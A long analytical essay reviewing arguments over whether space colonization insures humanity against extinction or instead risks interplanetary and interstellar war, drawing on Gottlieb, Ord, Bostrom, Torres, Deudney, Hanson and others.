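# Does space colonization reduce existential risk or breed interplanetary war?

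## The case for space settlement as insurance against extinction

Space settlement means permanent human communities beyond Earth, whether on the Moon or Mars, in rotating habitats in orbit, or perhaps one day around other stars. Many advocates argue that it would protect humanity from extinction, because a disaster that killed everyone on one world would leave people alive on another. Critics reply that it would create new dangers. The philosopher Émile P. Torres expects settlements around distant stars to fall into wars that no authority could prevent, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks that even settlements inside the solar system would put Earth at risk. Nobody has built a settlement yet, so both sides rely on theory and rough guesses at the odds.

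### What the insurance would cover

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, for example through a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than all that has occurred so far.

Some existential risks are not s-risks. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) imagines a society that has given up art, science and recreation and no longer remembers them. It has lost most of what humanity might have achieved, but nobody in it has to be in pain. If hostile aliens permanently enslaved everyone, both definitions would apply. Gottlieb does not count something as an s-risk just because more people would suffer, since any population growth has that effect. Lives would have to go far worse overall than they otherwise would.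 Even so, someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness, and who expects settlement to make s-risks worse, could oppose settlement while accepting that it helps prevent extinction.

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He held that the death of the last 1% would be a far greater loss than the death of the first 99%, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. The insurance argument depends on this view, because a city on Mars could do nothing for the billions who died on Earth and would almost entirely benefit the generations that followed. Most people disagree with Parfit. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, reports a survey in the United States and Britain in which 83% of participants ranked the three outcomes in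 the expected order, but only about 23.5% of those thought the difference between 99% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 99% dying.

### The argument and its third premise

Gottlieb gives the argument three premises. First, a catastrophe can end humanity, or bring down civilization everywhere, only if it reaches every group of people. Second, any one catastrophe is far less likely to reach every group if the groups are independent of one another. Third, settling space would make them independent. The conclusion is that settling space would make human extinction far less likely.

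How much a Mars settlement reduces the risk of extinction depends on how independent its dangers are from Earth's. Suppose Earth and Mars each faced a 1 in 100 chance of destruction in some century. The chance of losing both would be 1 in 10,000 if the dangers were independent, but 1 in 100 if a single cause always struck both. Gottlieb's definition of independence is looser than this calculation requires, because it says only that a disaster in one group must not *necessarily* cause a disaster in another. A plague that reached Mars nine times out of ten would meet that definition, but the Martians would have very little protection from it.

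Correlated risks are dangers that would strike Earth and its settlements together. Gottlieb concedes that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, may well be one of them. Distance helps with some others. A physics experiment that turned Earth into a black hole might destroy the Moon too, but a colony around another star would be out of reach of nearly everything except a nearby supernova or some exotic accident with the vacuum of space itself. Gottlieb follows the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is a standard work on existential risk, in concluding that settlement cannot secure the future by itself but could remove the uncorrelated portion of the risk, which might be large.

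A Mars base that needs spare parts and medicines from Earth would fail within a few years of Earth's end. Proponents therefore insist on a self-sufficient settlement, one that could survive and grow if all supplies from Earth stopped. Gottlieb says this would take a million people. One study put the smallest viable population at 110, but a settlement that small would be poor insurance because, as the study's author admitted, infertility, inbreeding or a bad accident could wipe it out.

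Gottlieb gives a "lower bound" of one hundred years for a Mars colony of a million people to become self-sufficient in food, citing a 2019 model by the planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt. Gottlieb uses food as the test because a colony that imports its food is not self-sufficient. The study's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert (2019), read the result less strictly, announcing that Mars could feed itself *within* a hundred years. Both readings assume that somebody carries out the model's scenario. According to *How to Feed a Mars Colony of 1 Million People*, a Space.com article, about 6,900 crewed ships would bring a million immigrants over the century, and the colonists would eat wheat, corn, sweet potatoes, crickets and lab-grown chicken. The colony would need some 9,000 miles of tunnels. The model also assumes that about 340,000 people would be born on Mars, but human reproduction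 on another planet is untested, as Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* points out.

A settlement cut off from Earth would have to produce its own food, which is the easy part to model. It would also have to make its own pumps, medicines and computer chips, or learn to live without them.

### Refuges on Earth, and who would pay

Refuges on Earth, such as sealed and stocked shelters underground or beneath the sea, may be a cheaper way for some people to survive. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, and co-authors compared them with space settlements. As Gottlieb reports, they concluded that if reducing the risk of global catastrophe is the only goal, refuges in space are unlikely to be the better choice, mainly because of their cost. Gottlieb answers that a shelter on Earth offers no protection against a massive asteroid impact, and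 he doubts that it would do better than a colony against any other threat. Launch costs are also falling. By 2018, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had cut the price of reaching low Earth orbit to $2,720 a kilogram, about a twentieth of what it had been.

Gottlieb's answer holds for an impact large enough to sterilize the planet, but it is weaker for smaller ones. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs left Earth with breathable air, liquid water and full gravity, so people emerging from a bunker after such an impact would have advantages that no settler on Mars has. A government could also build a shelter this decade. However, shelters and settlement may not compete for the same money. Ord suggests that settlement is inspiring enough to attract funds that would never have gone to shelters or pandemic control, and that it might even increase total spending on reducing existential risk.

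In an earlier paper, mainly about raising that money, Gottlieb is pessimistic. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for 0.76% of the well-being of someone alive today. People do seem to discount the future in roughly this way, though estimates vary greatly with the wording of the question. One survey found respondents willing to give up 45 lives in a hundred years to save one now, while another method gave a ratio of about three to one. Elected politicians have even shorter horizons. It is also not obvious that commerce would produce large settlements as a side effect. Mining the Moon for helium-3, a possible fusion fuel, would need a small outpost at most, and once it was running, people would again have to choose between more mining equipment now and a city for people not yet born. Gottlieb ends by warning that, without institutional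 change, large settlements may be most likely to arise in the same conditions that make s-risks highest.

### Musk, Bezos, Hawking and Rees

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, is the argument's best-known champion and has likened a Mars colony to a hard drive backup. *The Mars Delusion* (Wismayer, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Musk promised that people would reach Mars in under ten years and have a city there in perhaps twenty, "but for sure in 30, civilization secured". His plan left out the Moon, which he called "a distraction" in a January 2025 post quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*.

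A year later Musk reversed the order. SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon first, because that might take less than ten years and Mars more than twenty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). His stated motive was still insurance. The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to 'self-growing city' on the moon* quotes him as writing that the overriding priority was "securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster". By July he hoped to have tens of thousands of people at a lunar base within ten years. He conceded that this figure was rather outrageous, since only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon, according to Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026).

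The Moon could be settled sooner than Mars, but it is worse insurance. It is three days from Earth, while Mars is months away, so an infection or a missile from Earth could reach it much faster. Lunar soil is poor in carbon and nitrogen, which crops need. And settlers who can get a spare part within a week have little reason to learn to make their own.

In a December 2026 interview with the American magazine *Tablet*, Musk also proposed keeping backup copies of human knowledge "on the Moon, Mars and in deep space", according to Kommersant's *Маск назвал три угрозы, способные уничтожить цивилизацию* (2026). He named natural disaster, world war and uncontrolled AI as the threats that could destroy civilization. His example was the fall of the Western Roman Empire, after which western Europe lost the skill of building aqueducts. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства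 на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) objects that the history is more complicated, and that Musk has not explained what the copies would be stored on or how later generations would read them. An archive would also not insure against extinction, as a settlement is meant to. It could speed a recovery if people on Earth survived a collapse and still had radio dishes to receive the data or rockets to fetch it.

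Jeff Bezos, who founded the rival rocket company Blue Origin, wants people in space for other reasons. In a 2019 presentation, he proposed moving heavy industry off Earth and housing as many as a trillion people in O'Neill habitats, vast rotating cylinders of a kind the physicist Gerard O'Neill designed in the 1970s. He wants growth to continue without ruining Earth. He has said he dislikes the "plan B" argument, the idea of going to space to have a spare planet, because Earth is by far the best planet known. The two best-funded settlement programmes therefore have different rationales, and an objection to the insurance argument mostly doesn't apply to his.

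The physicist Stephen Hawking shared Musk's rationale. In his last years he repeatedly urged humanity to spread beyond Earth, and in 2017 he said it had about a century to do so. The cosmologist Martin Rees, in *On the Future* (2018), called it a dangerous delusion to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems. He argues that dealing with climate change is easy compared with making Mars habitable, and that nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as even the top of Everest. Rees also considers the danger grave, and in an earlier book he gave civilization only even odds of surviving this century. He and Hawking disagree partly because they are addressing different questions. Rees denies that settlement could rescue most people or excuse them from repairing their own planet, while Hawking was concerned with the survival of the species, which a few hundred thousand pioneers might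 in principle carry on. Rees even welcomes privately funded adventurers on Mars, as long as nobody regards them as a solution to Earth's problems.

### Bostrom on delay and safety

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring existential risk into academic debate, is often cited as giving a reason to settle space quickly. His paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling the accessible universe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each supported 10^10 people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived about a century, or some 3 × 10^9 seconds, each second of delay would prevent on the order of 10^14 lives. Bostrom also makes the estimate for simulated minds. A star could power about 10^42 computing operations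 a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. Each second of delay would then prevent about 10^29 lives.

Bostrom concludes that humanity should not rush into space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could speed up or slow down settlement by only years or decades. A delay would therefore waste only a tiny fraction of the possible future that extinction would eliminate. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. He writes in the abstract that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development, "i.e. the probability that colonization will eventually occur", rather than its pace.

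The title of Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" may cause some of the confusion. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia-style entry, notes that writers usually use the phrase for the value lost if expansion fails altogether, although Bostrom coined it for the value lost if expansion is delayed. Elsewhere, Bostrom turned the paper's conclusion into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

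Applied to settlement, the rule favours an early colony if that colony would lower existential risk. But on the same billion-year scale, waiting a century loses only one ten-millionth of the future, so the wait would be worthwhile if it made the eventual expansion safer by more than one chance in ten million. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), a group of fourteen that includes Torres, write in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that hurrying settlement could be the right priority if humanity can achieve it before a catastrophe and before some other technological breakthrough changes everything. Gottlieb, too, observes that the insurance argument doesn't require anyone to start now.

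### How much protection a settlement could give

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He puts the chance of one from misaligned AI at 1 in 10, and from all natural disasters together at 1 in 10,000. These are one person's careful judgements, and they include catastrophes that stop short of extinction.

Call U the risk from disasters that would kill everyone on Earth but spare a settlement, and s the chance that the settlement then survives alone. A settlement saves humanity in U × s of the cases. Call W the added risk, which settlement itself creates, of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. Settlement lowers the risk of extinction only if

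U × s > W.

A generous estimate of U excludes AI and assumes that a settlement would escape everything else. U is then 1/6 − 1/10, or 1 in 15. If the settlement has an even chance of surviving alone, the gain is 1 in 30. That would be an enormous benefit, and settlement would be worth having unless it added more than about three percentage points to the risk of total extinction. If only natural disasters are counted, U falls to 1 in 10,000 and the gain to 1 in 20,000, so a very slight new danger would cancel it. The asteroid or comet impact cited in popular arguments is only a small part of that natural risk, since Ord puts it at 1 in a million for the century.

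The case for settlement as insurance therefore depends almost entirely on the man-made risks between those two figures. After AI, the largest in Ord's table are engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, each at 1 in 30. Months of travel would act as a quarantine against many diseases, though perhaps not against one designed to stay hidden for a year or sent to Mars on purpose. Nobody can say whether a settlement would escape the unforeseen dangers.

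The numbers are illustrative, and their timing makes settlement look better than it should. Ord's century began in 2020, so it may end before a self-sufficient colony exists if building one takes a hundred years or more. Until one exists, s is close to zero. W could rise sooner, because the rockets, reactors and rivalries would exist well before a colony could survive without supplies from Earth.

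W is also narrower than the risk of war. A war between Earth and Mars that killed five billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not add to W if anyone survived on either planet.

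## Whether distant star systems could keep the peace

Torres argues that settling other stars would lead to wars so destructive that the risk of extinction could rise instead of falling. Torres published the argument in 2018, as Phil Torres, in the journal *Futures* and in a shorter essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. In Torres's view, settlers around different stars would become too unlike one another to trust each other. They would also be too far apart for any government to keep the peace among them, and threats of retaliation would fail. Some worlds would then attack out of fear.

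The philosopher John Danaher points out in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that this reasoning, strictly read, shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. Torres often seems to want a stronger conclusion, and the Nautilus essay calls conflict "extremely difficult to avoid".

### Divergence and distrust

Torres expects natural selection to produce new species on worlds with different environments, and technology that alters bodies and brains to do so much faster. Each settlement would also develop its own languages, religions and politics. One population might doubt that another was conscious, and so see nothing wrong with harming it.

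Distrust on this scale would create a security dilemma. One side arms to protect itself, its neighbour mistakes the weapons for preparations to attack and arms in turn, and this seems to confirm the first side's fears. Torres stresses that this can happen even when everyone wants peace.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, which post-biological beings would have left behind. His example is Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which minds live as software, copy themselves easily and have no genes to pass on. He thinks it is up to Torres to show that other causes of war, such as ideology, would still dominate in such a society. But a security dilemma doesn't require aggressive instincts, since two societies of peaceful software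 minds could still arm against each other if neither could tell what the other intended.

Ćirković also argues that the same divergence would happen on Earth, where people will also alter their bodies and minds, and where enemies can reach each other far more easily. If diversity always led to war, Torres would have to favour suppressing it at home, by force if necessary, which Ćirković finds repugnant. This is a good reply to the claim that diversity is dangerous in itself, but Torres's case depends on diversity combined with distance. On Earth, a government can get police or soldiers to both sides of a quarrel within about a day.

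### Government at a distance

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of one another, and that only a Leviathan, a power strong enough to restrain them all, can end that fear. Scholars of international relations call the absence of such a power anarchy. Torres doubts that any Leviathan could work across interstellar distances because it would respond too slowly, just as a police force on Earth would be useless if it took three weeks to answer a call.

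The star Gliese 581 is 20.4 light-years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there. If settlers there attacked a neighbour, Earth would find out about 20 years later. A fleet sent at once would take another 82 years to arrive, by which time everyone responsible might be long dead.

According to Gottlieb, the writer Kevin Kohler used the history of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to estimate how far a government can reach. He put the limit at about three months for a one-way message and six months for moving an army. Mars is within both limits. A radio signal gets there in minutes, and the Mariner 7 probe made the trip in 128 days in 1969, although the planets are well placed for a launch only about every 26 months. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, so a message would take 50 months,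 about seventeen times the limit. Even an imaginary ship moving at one and a half times the speed of light would need some 32 months. Gottlieb concludes that a government could reach about six light-months from its capital. Three light-months seems to fit Kohler's limits better, because a message would take six months to cover Gottlieb's distance, but neither radius includes another star.

Ćirković thinks that delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Kohler's figures suggest that real empires needed answers within months. To someone who expected to live for 10,000 years, 20 years might feel like two months does now, but longer lives would not slow down a rebellion or a weapons programme.

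Peace may not require a Leviathan. Countries on Earth have no world government, and some scholars argue that wars are rare between democracies and between countries that trade heavily with each other. According to Danaher, Torres replies that nothing guarantees that distant colonies would be democracies or would trade. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) agrees with Torres about enforcement at a distance, and proposes putting an AI enforcer in every star system instead.

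### Weapons and the advantage of the defender

Without a government, peace might depend on deterrence, which means preventing attacks by credibly threatening to retaliate. Torres gives two reasons to expect deterrence to fail. First, with perhaps billions of species in space, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Second, weapons have often developed faster than the defences against them, and even a short period of vulnerability could be fatal. Torres's examples of weapons include redirected asteroids, giant mirrors that focus sunlight and, in the *Futures* paper, devices that could destroy whole galaxies.

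Ćirković calculates that destroying the Milky Way by pulling its stars apart against their own gravity would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. Counting dark matter would raise the figure about tenfold. No known natural event releases that much energy. Even then, the stars would take tens of millions of years to drift apart, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

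This calculation matters most for the claim about extinction, because a war among many stars could end humanity only with a weapon that reached every settlement. Torres's best candidate is a particle accelerator that tips the vacuum of space into a more stable state, creating a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. Ćirković's energy figure doesn't rule this out, because the attacker would need only enough energy to start the process. He objects instead that nobody knows whether the vacuum is unstable.

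Weapons that could ruin a planet need no exotic physics. Janne Korhonen (2013) calculates in *MAD with aliens?* that a one-tonne object moving at a quarter of the speed of light carries the energy of about 0.7 gigatons of TNT, more than ten times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. About nine tonnes at that speed would match his estimate for all the world's nuclear weapons combined.

Ćirković still expects interstellar war to be rare. Defenders would know their own system, have their supplies at hand and could concentrate their forces. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. An invader who wanted raw materials could take them from billions of undefended stars, and one who wanted converts could broadcast to them. Danaher also sees little motive for war, since Hobbes's cycle of violence starts with people competing for the same scarce things, and worlds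 that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

These are strong arguments against wars of conquest and plunder, but they do much less to rule out an attack meant only to destroy a dangerous neighbour. The attacker wouldn't need to land an army or capture anything intact, and the defenders might have little warning. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might spot a large probe approaching at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before it hit.

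### A strike made out of fear

Korhonen's paper is mainly about aliens, but he says the same reasoning applies between colonies and their home worlds. His model is the early Cold War. In 1954 an advisory group to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. The planners reasoned that if war was bound to come, it was better to have it early. The United States never did this, partly because some Soviet warheads would have got through.

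An interstellar attacker would have the same problem. To escape punishment it must identify every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and have no third party willing to step in. If it is 95% sure of each of these, its chance of being attacked in return is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.185,

or nearly one in five. At 90% the chance is about one in three.

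Korhonen doubts that an attacker could be even that sure. Light from Gliese 581 is 20 years old when it reaches Earth, and a missile fired back at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive 82 years later, so it would be aimed at targets as they stood a century earlier. Any survivors would have time to recover. Korhonen says that a population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400, but he is right that this is a short reprieve on the timescale of interstellar settlement. Sister colonies might also hear of the attack and decide that the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone.

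Deterrence therefore looks stronger than Torres allows, but Korhonen's model has two gaps. It assumes that survivors could identify their attacker, which Torres doubts. It also leaves out the danger of waiting. A one-in-five chance of retaliation would deter a government that felt reasonably safe, but perhaps not one convinced that its neighbour would eventually attack, and a security dilemma tends to produce that conviction. Korhonen expressly excludes fanatics and accidents. These might never matter among a handful of settled systems, but a thousand systems would form almost 500,000 pairs, and war would break out somewhere even if it were very rare between any given pair.

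### Planning for the worst case

Torres proposes judging space settlement by maximin, a rule that favours the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of settling the stars is endless war and suffering among trillions, and the worst outcome of staying home is less terrible, maximin favours staying home, however unlikely the war may be. Torres therefore calls every second of delay "immensely desirable".

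Danaher objects that this reasoning strings together events that are each barely possible and then gives the result great weight because it would be so terrible. Many everyday activities would look unacceptable by that standard. He wants writers on existential risk to say how plausible a scenario must be before it should affect what people do. He adds that people who think this way are the most likely to launch a pre-emptive strike. Ćirković mocks the method by imagining a device that emits "rays of peace" and pacifies everyone within range, which he considers no sillier than a weapon that destroys galaxies.

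Some physicists have used the asteroid test, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. Ćirković uses a large asteroid impact as the benchmark, with the same probability as Ord (one in a million per century), and concludes that nobody should worry about vacuum decay. But the test requires a probability for the man-made risk, and nobody has a reliable one for a weapon that might exist in 10,000 years.

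Maximin may not favour staying on Earth. Humanity will eventually die out if it never leaves, and it could also suffer under a permanent tyranny. Torres must also judge that suffering on an interstellar scale would be worse than both. Someone who accepts that judgement could oppose settlement without maximin, by giving suffering extra weight.

### Competition without war

Even if defenders always won, expansion could go badly without anyone being attacked. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonists who settle around a star, build up an economy and launch "seeds" towards stars further out. Hanson argues that if nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed stars, the colonists at the frontier will be those who can sustain the highest average speed. Anyone who stops to enjoy a place, or spends its resources on good lives, falls behind. With each generation,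 more of the colonists at the frontier are those who put speed first, so what the first settlers wanted matters less and less.

Policing the frontier would be very hard. Hanson explained in a 1998 mailing-list exchange that if some colonists slipped ahead of the agreed pace, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. An unchecked race to colonize would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense even if no one died, because reaching the stars would use up most of the resources humanity could have done other things with.

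The selection effect needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson assumes short hops between stars, whereas probes sent directly over very long distances would pass through few generations, leaving competition less time to act. Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they agreed on binding rules before the first launch, they might still shape the frontier.

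Torres's essay assumes that no other species can colonize the universe. Ćirković replies that if humanity stays home and other species exist, they will spread their own values through the galaxy, and that if they are as warlike as Torres expects, Earth will be an easy target.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when such a meeting might happen. They assume that intelligent life has to get through several very unlikely steps. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within a given time grows as that time to the power n. With n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear far in the future, on planets of small, long-lived stars, which makes humanity look strangely early.

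They propose that "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly transform the space they control, are already filling the universe. A species like ours can arise only in space that these civilizations haven't yet taken, so it must arise early. We see no sign of them because they travel so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. The model implies that grabby civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe and that humanity might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

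If that is right, humanity can't count on having the universe to itself, but it has no need to hurry. A million-year pause would be half a percent of even the shortest wait. But the estimate depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that infrared surveys have found no obvious galaxies glowing with the waste heat of a vast civilization, but could miss machines that spread quietly, which might be much closer. Hanson and colleagues also allow that it may be desirable for our descendants not to become grabby at all.

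### The multiplication of suffering

Some researchers who prioritize reducing suffering worry about space settlement even if it is peaceful and people stay in control. Brian Tomasik argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2015), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that colonizing space would probably increase total suffering. In his first scenario, the spread of wild animals, settlers who made a dead planet green might fill it with creatures that mostly starve or are eaten while young. In the same organization's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor warn that a future in space could contain vastly more minds than have ever existed, so suffering would grow by a huge factor if things did not go "right enough".

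Good lives would multiply too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, agree that nearly all the expected good and bad in humanity's future lies in space, and they expect the balance to be good. Whether the balance is good depends on two ratios, which Gottlieb takes from Althaus. The first is how much good a person expects for each unit of bad, and the second is how much good that person thinks it would take to outweigh a unit of bad. To find the second, Althaus asks people how many happy inhabitants would make a world worth creating if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. Someone who answers 10,000 needs 100 happy people for each one who suffers. The future is worth having if the first ratio is higher than the second. Multiplying happy and unhappy lives by the same factor leaves both ratios unchanged, so growth alone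 would only enlarge the existing balance.

Gottlieb thinks space settlement might reduce suffering, since much suffering is a by-product of getting something else cheaply. Raising cattle on Mars, for example, would be so impractical that settlers would have good reason to perfect meat grown without animals. But Forethought warns that if defenders have the advantage, outsiders could not stop a cruel civilization from tormenting its own inhabitants. The natural protection that Ćirković relies on to prevent interstellar war would then also protect that civilization.

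Tomasik nevertheless advises against opposing settlement, because so many people care about humanity's spread into space. He would instead work on making such a future go well if it comes.

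## Whether settlements in the solar system would endanger Earth

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney considers places closer to Earth and a nearer future than Torres does. He discusses what he calls space expansionism, the programme of large-scale human activity and settlement beyond Earth. He fears wars between Earth and colonies on Mars, among the asteroids or in orbit. By Kohler's figures, one government could in principle rule both Earth and Mars, but Deudney doubts that one would.

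### Missiles as space weapons

Deudney starts with a weapon that already exists, the intercontinental ballistic missile, which travels through space to reach another continent in under half an hour. He calls it "the quintessential space weapon" (quoted in Boston Review) and concludes that the main effect of the space age so far has been to raise the risk of nuclear war.

Al Globus of the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement, replies in *Not so dark skies* (The Space Review, 2020) that blaming civilian space programmes for missiles is like blaming carmakers for tanks. He argues that these programmes contributed little to the missiles and that giving up settlement would leave them all in place. In *Dark Skies* (2020), a review of Deudney's book, Roy adds that propeller aircraft dropped the first nuclear bombs and that cruise missiles and torpedoes can carry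 warheads today. The space-warfare scholar Bleddyn Bowen thinks Deudney also undervalues satellites, which warn of attacks and let governments check that others are keeping arms treaties.

Most of this dispute has little bearing on settlement. The missiles show that governments have been quick to put weapons on rockets, but they are not evidence of what settlers would do, because nobody lives permanently in space.

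### Six dangers and how they connect

Deudney lists six ways in which settlement could lead to disaster:

- War. Worlds without a common government would fight over resources and strategic positions.
- Weaponised asteroids. People who can steer an asteroid away from Earth might also steer one towards it.
- Loosened arms restraints. Governments that felt threatened from space would abandon limits on nuclear and other dangerous weapons.
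- Totalitarian world government. Earth might unite against an outside enemy and lose its freedoms in the process.
- Alien descendants. Settlers would adapt to their new homes, perhaps with the help of genetic engineering, until they were no longer human.
- Unknown technologies. More groups of people experimenting out of one another's sight would produce more inventions that nobody had foreseen, some of them deadly.

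The chain of events would begin with the same divergence and distrust that Torres expects between settlements in different star systems. As people's bodies changed on different worlds, biological weapons would also become more tempting, because a plague might kill the people of another world without killing its makers. Fear of attack would then push Earth to rearm and concentrate power in a few hands.

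Earth would be at a disadvantage in such a conflict because it sits in a deep gravity well. Escaping from Earth takes about five times as much energy per kilogram as escaping from Mars, while anything sent towards Earth speeds up as it falls. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt. Deudney therefore expects a Martian colony to gain military superiority long before its population came near Earth's. However, Martians would depend on sealed habitats and machinery to breathe, and Globus thinks this fragility would make settlers careful not to provoke anyone.

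According to Globus, Deudney grades war and asteroid attack as catastrophic, looser restraints and totalitarian government as serious, and only alien descendants and unknown technologies as existential. The disagreement about extinction is therefore partly about who counts as human. Cody Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, objects that Deudney treats the gradual replacement of humans by a different species as much like extinction, and hardly considers whether those descendants might have good lives. It would be a catastrophe on any view if they wiped out everyone on Earth, but many people who worry about existential risk would call it a success if they simply became different and flourished.

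Deudney wants humanity to forgo colonies on Mars and the asteroids, along with very large structures in orbit, "for at least several centuries", in a passage quoted in Milligan's *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024). Crawford's *Book Review* (2022) reports that Deudney confirmed he does not mean forever, pointing to a passage in which he accepts that humanity must eventually leave Earth to survive. In the meantime, he would keep scientific missions and satellites that monitor Earth. George Perkovich lists Deudney's other proposals in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point for Space* (2022): scrapping nuclear ballistic missiles, banning weapons in orbit that attack satellites, and having the big space powers run asteroid defence jointly.

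### Asteroids as weapons

The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons of energy, nearly 8,000 times the combined yield of all nuclear weapons built since 1945. Both figures come from *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of the asteroid Dimorphos by crashing a spacecraft into it. This was the first test of a method for protecting Earth from asteroids.

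Aiming an asteroid at Earth is much harder than making one miss. Earth orbits at about 30 kilometres a second, so it travels its own radius, 6,371 kilometres, in about three and a half minutes. An asteroid headed for the centre of the planet will miss if it arrives a little more than three and a half minutes early or late. With ten years' warning, changing its speed by about two centimetres a second would be enough, since that adds up to some 6,300 kilometres. This estimate treats the drift as a straight line, and in a real orbit an even smaller push can work.

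Suppose an attacker picks an asteroid that would have passed a million kilometres from Earth. To make it hit in ten years, the attacker must change its speed by about three metres a second, with an error of less than 1%. That is roughly 160 times the change needed to make an asteroid headed for Earth miss over the same period. The effect of a push depends on what the asteroid is made of, and sunlight will alter its path slightly over the years. The attacker could correct the course along the way, but a defender who noticed early enough would need only a small push to make the asteroid miss.

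Globus argues that nuclear weapons are better weapons than asteroids in almost every respect. They are small, easy to hide and quick to aim, and an attacker can use one against a single city. A large asteroid would be in a public catalogue, might not come near a given target for centuries, and would take years to arrive. However, Founders Pledge cites a 2002 study by RAND, an American research organization, which concluded that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find smaller asteroids with the force of nuclear weapons. Even then, the asteroid would take months to reach its target.

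Deudney answers that industry would solve the aiming problem. In *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023), he writes that mining asteroids and building with them would require people to redirect them precisely, routinely and on a massive scale. Globus expects miners to take the factory to the asteroid instead and send home only the refined metal, but that would also require good aim. Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, imagines metal returning to Earth inside large gliding bodies that splash down near a port. These loads would be far too small to threaten humanity, but the companies sending them would gain practice at aiming objects at Earth.

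In the same article, Deudney concedes that countries on Earth would have little reason to attack one another with large asteroids, since the climate damage would also ruin the attacker. He considers such attacks plausible once there are colonies, because Martians would not share Earth's climate. Founders Pledge agrees that the risk may rise then but still thinks asteroid weapons are unlikely to be developed. This is partly because a society able to move large asteroids could probably build something better, such as powerful beam weapons.

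This is a good reason to worry less about asteroids, but not to worry less about war. Globus claims that once asteroids are set aside, the dangers of war, broken treaties and totalitarian government are much less of a concern. Yet he also says that nuclear weapons could devastate a whole planet by causing a nuclear winter. Martians with nuclear weapons would be as safe from that winter as from an asteroid's dust, and Earth would have as much reason to fear them.

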